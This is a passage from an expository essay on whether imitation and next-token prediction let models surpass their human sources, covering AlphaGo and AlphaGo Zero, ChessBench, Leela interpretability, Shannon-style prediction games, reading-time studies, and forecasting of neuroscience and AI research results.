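Like the chess models that take a rating, the 12-layer network could play at a requested rank. It won 49% of games against a fixed opponent when set to 1 dan and 68% when set to 9 dan. Raising the setting by eight ranks therefore raised its strength by about 135 rating points, less than one Go rank. Adding search helped more. With 100,000 simulated continuations per move, the network won 87% of games against the version without search, a difference of about 325 points. The rank setting could make the network choose moves more like a 9 dan player's, but it couldn't make the network read ahead as such a player does.

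### How much of AlphaGo came from people

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Most of its training went beyond learning from human games, and it also used search to choose its moves. People often omit both facts when they cite AlphaGo as a program that learned from human games and then surpassed humans.

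Silver and colleagues first trained a network to imitate KGS players ranked 6 to 9 dan, who are strong amateurs, using 28.4 million positions from their games. The network predicted their moves with 57.0% accuracy.

A copy of this network then played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely. After one day, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, with neither network using search. The improved network drew its moves at random from its learned probabilities. If the original did too, lowering its temperature might have provided part of the same gain, because self-play concentrates probability on the moves that win.

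Next, Silver and colleagues trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Training it on the human games failed because the network memorized who had won each game. They instead trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

During a match, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations. It repeatedly follows promising moves through the tree to a new position, evaluates that position, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. The human-trained network steers the search toward plausible moves. To evaluate a position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout, in which a much simpler predictor, also trained on human games, plays both sides to the end. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it explored most often.

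Silver and colleagues removed parts of the program and rated each resulting version. All the versions below ran on a single machine with 5 seconds per move.

| Version | Data behind it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained network, no search | Human games | 1517 |
| Human-trained network with search and playouts | Human games | 2416 |
| Full program, with the value network added | Human games and self-play | 2890 |
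| Full program without the human-trained network | Self-play, and a simpler predictor trained on human games | 2077 |

On this scale, Pachi (2 dan) is rated 1298 and the best commercial programs (6 dan) are rated around 1900. The human-trained network won 55% of its games against Pachi, so it was about 2 or 3 dan, well below the 6 to 9 dan players it had learned from.

Search added about 900 points without any self-play. That still left the program about 490 points below Fan Hui, who was rated 2908, so it would have scored about 6% against him. The value network, which came from self-play, closed nearly all of that gap. More hardware might have closed some of it instead, since running the full program on many machines added another 250 points.

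The human games still mattered, since replacing the human-trained network with the simpler predictor lowered AlphaGo's rating by about 800 points. The human-trained network also worked better inside the search than the copy improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves. AlphaGo's parts depend on one another, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit among them. But human data alone did not produce a professional-level player in any of these tests, and without search the network was worse than the people it learned from. AlphaGo is evidence that imitation can be a good start for other methods, but it doesn't show that imitation surpasses the people it copies.

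### A program that imitates its own search

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced, used no human games. It began with random moves and played itself, running a search before each move. The program recorded π(a), the share of the search's visits that went to each move *a*, and *z*, the result of the game (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss). Training then lowered the loss

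loss = (z − v)² − [sum of π(a) × log p(a) over all moves a]

where *v* is the network's prediction of the result and p(a) is its probability for move *a*. (A further small term discourages large weights.) The second part is the cross-entropy loss of imitation training. The demonstrator is the same network with search added, which usually picks much better moves than the network alone. Each time the network improves, so does the search that it guides, and the demonstrator stays ahead of the student. Proposition 1 doesn't hold this process back, because it only compares a model with a fixed set of demonstrators.

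To compare this with learning from people, the researchers trained a second network of the same design on KGS games. It predicted human professionals' moves and the results of their games better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Both programs searched before moving, so the difference in playing strength came from what they had learned.

A strong player can predict human moves poorly because it chooses moves that people don't. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common corner sequences from professional play and later favoured variations that were new to human players. No network could have learned those variations by copying human games.

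The AlphaGo Zero paper suggests that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained with it. DeepMind (2017) went further in its announcement, calling AlphaGo Zero "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The first statement fits the comparison if training stops at imitation, but it doesn't follow that human data hold a program back once self-play begins. AlphaGo Master used human data and the newer training method, and it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, but Master also used hand-designed inputs, so the human games may not be the reason it lost.

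Silver and colleagues also tested the final AlphaGo Zero network without search. It was rated 3055, which is about professional level and close to the 3144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which used search and ran on many machines. With search, the same network was rated 5185. After 40 days of learning to imitate its own searches, the network was still more than 2,100 points weaker without search than with it.

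### Adding search to a model of people

If imitation misses the calculation, adding a search should make people who calculate easier to predict. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested this in chess. Maia-3 first lists the 16 moves to which it assigns the highest probability, given the players' ratings. Stockfish scores each move, and a small network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. The goal is to predict the move the person played, even if it wasn't the best one.

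Matilda raised top-1 accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% in blitz games by Lichess players rated above 3000. Carlson trained pairs of models on the same data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without, to find out how much of this kind of gain comes from search. The scores lowered the average loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% for those above 3000. Without the scores, the extra training on strong players' games improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. The scores helped most, by 41%, in positions where Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

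Carlson concludes that search helps only with players whose calculation goes beyond what the human-trained model has learned. The chess evidence on weaker players is limited, because Matilda received no Stockfish scores for blitz games by players rated below 2800. Its small gains there therefore don't show whether the scores would have helped. The rise among players above 2800 is more convincing, because all their games had scores.

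Carlson's Go test used a network from KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play. In 2024 KataGo's developer, David Wu, released a separate network trained only to predict human moves, given the player's rank or, for professionals, the period in which they played. KataGo can combine this network with its usual search to play in a more human style.

Adding search results to the human-trained network made almost no difference to how well it predicted the moves of amateurs ranked 5 dan and above. For professionals, it lowered the prediction loss by 1.8% in games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% in games from 2025. Most of the earlier games predate strong Go programs, so the professionals in those games can't have learned their moves from one. They apparently used calculation to find moves that the imitating network had missed.

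The result for amateurs is surprising because AlphaGo's human-trained network played much worse than the amateurs it had learned from. One explanation is that average loss counts every move equally, while a single misread battle can decide a game. KataGo's newer network may also have learned more of what amateurs see. And the amateur models trained on only about 206,000 to 249,000 moves, which may be too few to detect a small benefit.

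### Ten million games with Stockfish's labels

To build a data set called ChessBench, Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million Lichess games but discarded the moves people played. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning after it. The data set has about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years to produce. The team then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a network predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the one with the highest.

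The largest network earned a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess in 174 blitz games. This is far above the ratings of most of the people whose games supplied the positions, but the demonstrator was Stockfish rather than those players.

The rating also includes some help from Stockfish. In winning positions the network sometimes switched between ways to win, because it gave them all nearly the same score. When its top five moves all had estimated winning chances above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, Stockfish chose among them. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) objects to calling networks like this one grandmasters, because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested any of these networks in games with classical time limits.

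In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data. With a gap of 412 points, the network would be expected to score about 8.5% against Stockfish. The network failed 4.6% of chess puzzles and Stockfish failed 0.2%. Chess masters who reviewed the network's games found that most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder, the kind of mistake that search prevents.

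A larger network might come closer, but the gains shrank as the networks grew. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size from there added only 40. A better teacher didn't help the smallest network. When Stockfish had ten times as long to label each move, the network's puzzle score stayed about the same, at 83.3% instead of 84.0%.

The smallest network also did much worse when the starting position was unfamiliar. Its rating against programs was 2054 in standard chess but 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. Lichess rates the two variants separately, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Programs that search can work out the consequences of moves in an unfamiliar position, while this network depends on what it learned from ordinary games.

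### Look-ahead inside a single pass

A network that plays without search might still do something like searching internally. Miłosz and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found evidence of this in a Leela network. While choosing its next move, the network appeared to represent good moves that would come later in the line.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed the computation in one of Leela's networks in more detail. They approximated its layers with components that each respond to something recognizable, such as an enemy knight or a square where the queen threatens checkmate. By suppressing a component and measuring the change in a move's probability, they could trace which considerations led to that move. They found that the network, which has the same number of layers for every position,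 processes its candidate moves largely in parallel. An engine such as Stockfish instead plays out one line after another and can look deeper if it has more time.

In the position that Lin and colleagues examined most closely, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind another capture at 35.8%. It represented both the bishop's support for the queen and the enemy rook's defence of the area. It also seemed to give too much weight to defending one of White's own pawns, which favoured the safer move. A mate in one takes almost no look-ahead, so this case shows how the network weighs attack against defence rather than how far ahead it can calculate.

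A 2025 study by Sandmann and colleagues, also described by Miłosz and colleagues, suggests that the pattern is common. In puzzles with only one winning move, a smaller Leela network often found that move in its middle layers, but the final layer replaced it with a safer one. The researchers could restore most of these winning moves by adjusting the network's internal activity. Like the skill vector in Chess-GPT, this shows that a network can contain better moves than the ones it plays.

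Miłosz and colleagues trace the problem to what Leela's network learned to imitate, which was the share of visits each move received in a search, as in AlphaGo Zero. Those shares are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search. A sacrifice that wins only with an exact follow-up may be right for a program that searches on every later move but wrong for one that doesn't. The training games were also played with search, so they contain few of the positions that a network reaches when it plays without it.

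To correct this, they had the strongest released Leela network play itself without search and rewarded it for good results. A penalty kept it from abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising. After about 2,000 training steps, its score on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and it solved 81% of mates in four, up from 77%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

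Training mostly taught the network to choose moves it had already ranked highly. The right move had been the original network's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Training recovered no solution that the original had given less than about a 5% probability. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest gains in tactics but lost about 260 rating points in ordinary play, so solving more puzzles is not a reliable sign of a stronger player.

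### Which labels carry the search

Ruoss and colleagues trained three small networks, each with 9 million parameters, on different kinds of label from Stockfish. The first learned to copy Stockfish's best move. The second learned the value of each position, and played the move that led to the worst position for the opponent. The third learned the value of every legal move. The table gives their ratings relative to the network that copied moves.

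| What the student learned | Labels from the same games | Same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's best move | 0 | 0 |
| Value of each position | +257 | +264 |
| Value of each legal move | +492 | +252 |

Labelling every legal move produces about 30 times as many labels from the same games, which explains the large advantage in the middle column. With equal numbers of labels, learning the values of positions worked about as well as learning the values of moves, and both were about 250 points better than copying.

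Ruoss and colleagues think this is mainly because a best-move label discards most of what the search found. Suppose Stockfish gives three moves winning chances of 70%, 69% and 5%. The label records only the first move. A student trained to predict that label incurs the same training loss whether it puts its remaining probability on the second move, which is almost as good, or on the third, which probably loses the game. A student trained to predict the winning chances is penalized if it rates those two moves alike.

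The results fit this explanation. When both students had labels from a million games, the one that copied moves chose Stockfish's best move 56.7% of the time, and the one that learned the values of positions chose it 58.5% of the time. But the copying student solved only 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 77.5% for the other. Since the two matched Stockfish about equally often, the copying student's other moves must have been worse. As with the early Go networks, the share of correct moves didn't show how bad the wrong ones were.

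Part of the advantage may come from how the students play, because the comparison gives them equal data but not equal computation. A copying student runs its network once per move, while the others run theirs about 30 times, once for each legal move. The student that learned the values of positions also evaluates the position that each legal move would produce, which amounts to a search one move deep.

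AlphaZero and Leela show a similar pattern. Each learns move probabilities from its search and values from the results of its games. Ruoss and colleagues tested choosing moves without search, using either the probabilities or the values.

| Program | Plays its likeliest move | Plays the move with the best value | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

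Choosing by value was better in both programs, by 215 and 126 points, though it again used more computation. A game's result depends on everything that happened after the position, so it carries information about the future much as an engine's score does. But a single result is a noisy label, and AlphaGo's value network needed millions of separate self-play games to learn from such results.

A label that describes moves can include more than the best one. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that copying would largely catch up if the student learned from the teacher's scores for all the moves, but they didn't test this. Leela's result offers some support. Its network learned what share of its search had gone to each move, and by playing the likeliest move after a single run of the network, it reached a rating of 2292. The largest ChessBench network reached 2299 by estimating the value of every legal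 move. The two networks differ in design and training data, so this isn't a controlled test. Human game records are closest to the least informative of these labels, since they name one move per position and don't show how much worse the alternatives were.

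## Humans and models at predicting the next word

A Go network can predict experts' moves about as well as a strong amateur and still play several ranks below that amateur. Similarly, even small, early language models predict the next word of a document better than people do, but write much worse.

### Guessing letters and betting on them

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon tested how predictable English is by having people guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. The text had no capitals or punctuation, and the space counted as a 27th letter. In one passage, the guesser got 89 of 129 letters right and made most of their errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version, the guesser kept trying until each letter was right, and needed only one try for 79 of 102.

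Shannon used the number of tries to estimate the entropy of English, which is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach. If qᵢ is the share of letters that take *i* tries, the entropy in bits per letter lies between

lower bound = sum of i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i

upper bound = −[sum of qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ]

Suppose someone guesses 80% of the letters on the first try and the rest on the second. They may be 80% sure of every letter, which corresponds to 0.72 bits per letter. Or they may be certain of 60% of the letters and think two options are equally likely for each of the others, which corresponds to 0.4 bits. Both cases produce the same number of tries, so counting tries can only give a range for the bits per letter. For a guesser who had seen the previous 100 letters, Shannon's range was 0.6 to 1.3 bits. The lower bound strictly holds only for a perfect predictor, but he thought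 it was low enough to hold for people too.

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, narrowed the range by having people bet. The player starts with one unit of money and divides it among the 27 symbols before each letter appears. Money on the right symbol pays 27 times the stake, and the player loses the rest. If the player has *S* units after *n* letters, the estimate is

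bits per letter = [1 − (1/n) × log₂₇ S] × log₂ 27

A player's score is the average cross-entropy loss of their bets, so people and models can be compared on the same scale. A player who always spreads their money evenly ends with one unit and scores 4.75 bits, while one who always puts half of it on the right letter scores 1 bit.

Twelve people spent about five hours each betting on 75 characters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. They averaged 1.59 bits per character, where lower is better. The best scored 1.29, and their pooled bets scored 1.25. People tend to overrate unlikely events when they bet, as *Evaluating the Human Language Model* notes, so these scores may understate what they know. A neural network of an older type than today's language models later scored 1.31 on the same characters after adapting to the rest of the book.

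Until then, researchers had generally assumed that people predicted text better than machines. In a note from the 1990s, Kontoyiannis asked what makes humans so much more efficient than machines at this kind of estimate. Mahoney wrote in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* that predicting text as well as a human does is equivalent to solving artificial intelligence.

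*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for three open models on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The last column of the table below converts their perplexities to Shannon's units, assuming 4.5 characters per token, typical of web pages.

| Model | Right first time | Perplexity per token | Bits per character, roughly |
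|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 48% | 29 | 1.1 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 55% | 18 | 0.9 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 58% | 12 | 0.8 |

By the same conversion, the best of the twelve bettors had a perplexity of about 56. This comparison is rough because the texts differ and the perplexities have wide margins of error. But the bettors did not have to predict capitals or punctuation, which should have made their task easier.

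Newer models predict much better, but their developers report results on a different scale. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives an average loss per token of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for a recent model, both measured on the company's own code, which is probably more predictable than prose. Nobody knows how much further the loss can fall, because the true entropy of the text, which Shannon was trying to estimate, is unknown.

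### Sixty people against GPT-3

Shlegeris and colleagues tested people on the kind of text that models learn from. On their website, a player guessed each token in a random stretch of a web page, seeing the right answer before guessing the next. The 60 players were staff and advisers of the researchers' lab or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour.

The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. The 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo did better than every player, so it met the strong grade against this group.

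Practice made little difference. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

Flaws in the set-up don't seem to explain the result. Players couldn't enter line breaks and some other invisible tokens, so the researchers left those questions out, about 6% of the total. They also considered whether the models had memorized the test pages, but this is unlikely because GPT-Neo and GPT-J were almost exactly as accurate on parts of the Pile they had trained on as on parts they had not.

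GPT-2 also did better than people whose guesses were pooled. Shlegeris and colleagues cite an experiment from *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2022), in which 50 people and GPT-2 predicted the next word in a podcast transcript. The people's pooled guesses were right 28% of the time, and GPT-2 was right 36% of the time. GPT-2 therefore met the medium grade, although a single transcript is a small test.

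### Working out human perplexity from pairs

Perplexity is harder to measure in people because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues asked 54 people simpler questions and inferred the probabilities from their answers.

In each round, the player read up to 120 tokens of a web page and saw two candidates for the next one: the true token and one generated by the smallest version of GPT-2. The player then chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the true one. A player who gave the true token 80% judged the other candidate a quarter as likely.

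Enough of these ratios would give the player's probability for the true token. Suppose there are only two alternatives, one half as likely as the true token and one a quarter as likely. The true token's probability is then 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. In general, if r(x) is how likely token *x* seems compared with the true token,

probability of the true token = 1 / [sum of r(x) over all tokens x]

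Computing the full sum would take about 50,000 questions for each position in the text. Most of the sum comes from a few likely tokens, so the researchers asked only about tokens sampled from GPT-2. They divided each ratio by the probability GPT-2 gave that token, so that tokens GPT-2 often produces would not count too heavily. The average of the results estimates the sum.

Using GPT-2 this way gave players a reason not to answer honestly. Someone who thought GPT-2 wrote exactly like a person would see no difference between the candidates and answer 50% every time. The researchers therefore weighted the scores by GPT-2's probability for the correct token. Under this rule, players do best if they answer as though the wrong candidate were a random token.

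Finally, the researchers averaged the loss over 120 positions, assuming that all the players had the same probabilities. By this estimate, people had a higher perplexity than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. With only about ten candidates per position, the questions can miss tokens that people find likely but GPT-2 does not. The sum is then too small, which makes people look like better predictors than they are. When the researchers tested the method on two models whose true loss they knew, its estimates were too low by up to half a bit per token, even with about 40 candidates.

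In the other direction, the method heavily penalizes players whose confidence is badly calibrated. A player who gives the true token a 1% chance implies that the other candidate is 99 times as likely. That one answer can outweigh the rest for that position. Some players also found the scoring confusing, and the 11 options limited how precisely they could express their confidence. The figure for human perplexity is therefore unreliable, but the ranking is more reliable, since people still came out behind when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random half of the players.

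A better-known figure favours people but has weaker support. In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro gave humans a perplexity of about 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a study in which people rated how human sentences seemed, but didn't predict words. The researchers fitted a curve relating these ratings to models' perplexities, then extended it far beyond their best model to where human writing would lie.

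### Was the contest fair?

Tokens are often fragments of words, which the players had little experience of guessing. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably. They are unsure why. Fragments may have confused the players, but the filter also removes many rare names, which models predict better than people do, so the smaller gap may understate the models' advantage. In the paired comparisons, limiting the analysis to whole words didn't change the conclusion.

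Poor calibration can't explain the guessing game, because players gave a single guess and no probability.

A stronger objection is that the models had trained for the task and the people had not. Chess programs are considered superhuman because they beat champions who have spent their lives on the game, but there are no comparable experts at guessing tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that, with enough practice, some people might beat GPT-2's smallest version or the larger GPT-Neo. They think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger models. Five hours of practice is too little to settle this, but a player scoring 29% would have to nearly double their score to match GPT-3's 56%.

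People might also predict better than their guesses suggest. They read expected words faster than unexpected ones, even when they couldn't have named the word beforehand. If readers unconsciously predict as well as language models do, their reading speed should reflect it.

### Why models make poor stand-ins for readers

Psychologists test this by comparing how long people spend on each word with the word's surprisal, a model's loss on that word. In early studies, the models that predicted text best also explained reading times best. In studies from about 2022 onward, models that predicted text better explained reading times worse. Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026), argue that the newer models easily predict many words that readers do not expect. This counts against the idea that readers have a hidden ability to match the models, although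 reading speed depends on more than prediction.

Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage to two kinds of memory. The first is memory of the training text. A model that has read many times that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo can easily finish the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers never knew the answer or have forgotten it. A child may have encountered 100 million words of English by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. As this account predicts, proper names surprise models much less than they surprise readers, and the gap is wider for larger models. Models trained on less text match people's reading times better.

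Models also remember text almost perfectly because they can look up any earlier word that still fits in their input, whereas readers of a long novel lose track of minor characters. When a passage is repeated, models give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people predict them less accurately. Weakening a model's access to earlier words usually makes its predictions match human reading times more closely. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence as preliminary because few experiments have varied either kind of memory directly.

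A model's memory of its training text pools what many people wrote down, so it can use facts that most individual readers could not, such as where Elvis was born. Its memory of the earlier text on the page comes from the design of the network rather than from the people who wrote the training text. Both kinds of memory help a model predict text without working out anything that people didn't know. The contests between humans and models are therefore weak evidence that predicting people takes more skill than those people have.

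Another way to study readers' expectations is the cloze task, in which people see the start of a sentence and supply the next word. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) found that GPT-2's probabilities explained reading times better than people's cloze answers on four of six measures. Part of the reason is that the 40 to 90 answers collected per sentence are too few to distinguish a fairly unlikely word from a very unlikely one. When Nair and Oh replaced GPT-2's exact probabilities with counts from an equally small sample of its guesses, its overall advantage disappeared. People may therefore have finer expectations than their answers reveal. This limitation affects estimates of human perplexity but not top-1 accuracy.

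In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared models' next-word predictions with people's answers to 3,085 sentence openings. Larger models matched the answers better, whereas recent work on reading times has found the opposite trend. The openings were short and written for experiments, so knowledge of facts and memory of earlier pages probably mattered less than in ordinary text.

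Even the best model gave a probability of only about 25% to words that 75% of people had chosen. Jacobs and Grobol see this as poor calibration in the model. The task could also explain it, because people who have to name one word may give their best guess instead of choosing at random among the words they consider possible. This would concentrate their answers much as a low temperature concentrates a model's.

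In a study of brain activity, *Encoding EEG Signals to Examine Human-Like Next-Word Prediction Behaviour in Language Models*, Quach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that advanced models predict the next word about as accurately as people. Models had a larger lead in the token-guessing game, but that lead also narrowed on whole words, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of text probably matters too, since a page full of names favours a model more than a simple story does. Quach and colleagues also found that larger models didn't consistently come closer to the way people process language.

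### Readers guess, but writers know

The people who lost these contests were guessing the next word of someone else's text, whereas the people who wrote the models' training data knew what they meant to say. One of the test passages was a news story about a marketing director who "has flying squirrels and tree branches on the brain". A reader who reaches "on the" has to guess the word "brain", which the journalist had already chosen.

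Models probably do exceed the people whose writing trained them at predicting what *other* people wrote. The journalist would presumably do no better than the volunteers at guessing the next word of a stranger's article. But the training data recorded the journalist writing a story, and these contests don't test how well the model writes.

GPT-2 predicted text better than people but wrote less coherently, which shows how different the two skills are. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to consider every plausible continuation, while a writer needs only one good one. A predictor also has to learn many details that help it guess the next token but have little effect on whether the text makes sense.

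Occasional nonsense also raises the loss only slightly. If a model gives 1% of its probability at every token to continuations that make no sense, its loss rises by about 0.015 bits per token, whereas the larger GPT-Neo's loss is about 0.7 bits lower than the smaller one's. Yet a 500-token page sampled from that model at temperature 1 would contain about five pieces of nonsense.

A prediction test also doesn't measure how errors compound, because the true text replaces each wrong guess. When a model writes, it has to continue from its own mistakes.

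Predicting text as well as people do is therefore a much easier test than Mahoney supposed. Still, models tend to gain new abilities as their predictions improve. According to OpenAI, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 used step-by-step reasoning well at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

But two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in skill. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss measures only the pretrained model and leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), the Chinese news site IT之家 reports Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, with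 a loss of 0.876 compared with 0.902, but scores lower on the index, at 137 compared with 149.

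## Predicting results that the writers did not know

Scientists planning an experiment don't know how it will turn out, whereas the writer of a news story knows the next word. If a model trained on earlier papers predicts the result better than a group of experts who pool their knowledge, the model may have learned something that none of the papers' writers knew.

### Picking the real abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test with 200 pairs of abstracts. One abstract in each pair was published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote the other by keeping the background and methods but changing the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. They also changed any later sentence that would have revealed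 the change.

Human experts read both versions and picked the one they thought was real. The researchers measured each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the less surprising one as the model's choice.

The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the experts' average of 63.4%. The 171 experts averaged about ten years' experience in neuroscience. Counting only answers from the fifth of experts who rated their expertise on the question highest raised the human score to 66.2%. Base models did better than their chat versions, so the further training that turns a base model into a chat model can't explain the models' lead.

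This meets the weak grade. Testing the strong grade would be difficult because each expert answered only nine questions. Even if all 171 experts were equally skilled, two or three would probably get all nine right by luck.

A majority vote among experts would be harder for the models to beat than individual experts' answers. About five experts answered each of the 200 questions. If each had a 63.4% chance of being right and their errors were independent, a majority vote of five would be right 74% of the time, and it would take eleven experts to outscore the models. Real experts share some misconceptions, so it might take more. Still, pooling the opinions of a modest number of specialists could plausibly account for much of the models' lead.

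The questions that experts found hard were mostly not the ones that models found hard (a correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another). This counts against this explanation, because a model that had only averaged the experts' beliefs should struggle where they do. But five answers per question give a very rough measure of difficulty for experts, which would lower the correlation anyway.

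### Had the models seen the answers?

Luo and colleagues checked whether models had memorized the abstracts by comparing how well a model predicts a passage with how much ordinary compression software shrinks it. A passage that is easy to predict but hard to compress has probably been memorized. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. However, for models whose training data are public, the check barely distinguished scientific papers in the training data from those outside it. The check can detect a famous speech that appears many times in the data, but it may miss a paper that appears once.

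The better evidence comes from small models that could not have memorized the answers, because the researchers trained them from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022 and left out preprints and the test abstracts. A model with 124 million parameters scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and one with 774 million scored 72%.

Another kind of leak, in which the background in an abstract hints at the result, is harder to rule out. Scientists write their abstracts after seeing the results and choose the background to suit. A scientist who found that a brain region mattered, for example, will probably introduce that region early on. Models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered results, so they were using the rest of the abstract, but we can't tell whether they relied on the science or on how the author framed it. The experts had the same clues, though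 they may have been worse at using them.

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a follow-up study, models trained on reversed text also did well on BrainBench. These models read the conclusion first and the methods last, so they can't have been forecasting a result from a method. The test measures how well a model can judge whether the parts of a finished abstract fit together. That task is related to forecasting an experiment's result but is probably easier.

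### Which research idea will work better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Their system reads descriptions of two research ideas, without their results, and predicts which one did better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs was published after June 1, 2024, the cut-off date for the underlying model, GPT-4.1.

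Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas, each labeled with the winner, and gave it a tool to search for older papers, so the system isn't a base model. It picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs.

Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which the researchers call no better than guessing. This is a little harsh. They asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model guessing at random each time would have scored 25%.

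The researchers also recruited 25 specialists in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 difficult pairs. This time there was a pooled comparison:

| Forecaster | Correct on the 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 64.4% |

The system therefore met the medium grade. It also beat the best expert on each topic, even though the researchers chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs, which inflates their scores. But it beat them by only two pairs and the majority vote by seven, so a larger test could give different results.

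Pooling these experts' opinions wouldn't have helped, because they seem to have had little idea which method would win. They agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people guessing at random in groups of five. The system had learned from the results of thousands of comparisons rather than from people's expectations. This partly answers Sutton's objection that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

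The 6,000 results weren't enough by themselves, since the same training raised an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, only from 45.0% to 53.7%. GPT-4.1 had presumably learned more from its earlier training that the new training could build on. Pooling in a broad sense can still explain GPT-4.1's performance, since each result was in somebody's paper, but perhaps no one knew the pattern across the papers.

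The pattern could be shallow. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features the system might rely on, such as how specialized an idea was, and tested 289 of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when the feature favoured the winning idea and 68.5% when it didn't. The system evidently uses some of these features, or things correlated with them, but it has other information too.

The cleanest test used 33 pairs from experiments that had never appeared online. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

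Newer studies also suggest that models forecast better when they learn from past results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past outcomes matched or beat much larger general-purpose ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments from nine research settings. Giving models knowledge gained from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. This could help more than switching to a different model or having the model reason for longer. Both findings compare models with other models, so they don't show whether the forecasts beat those of a group of experts.

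### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

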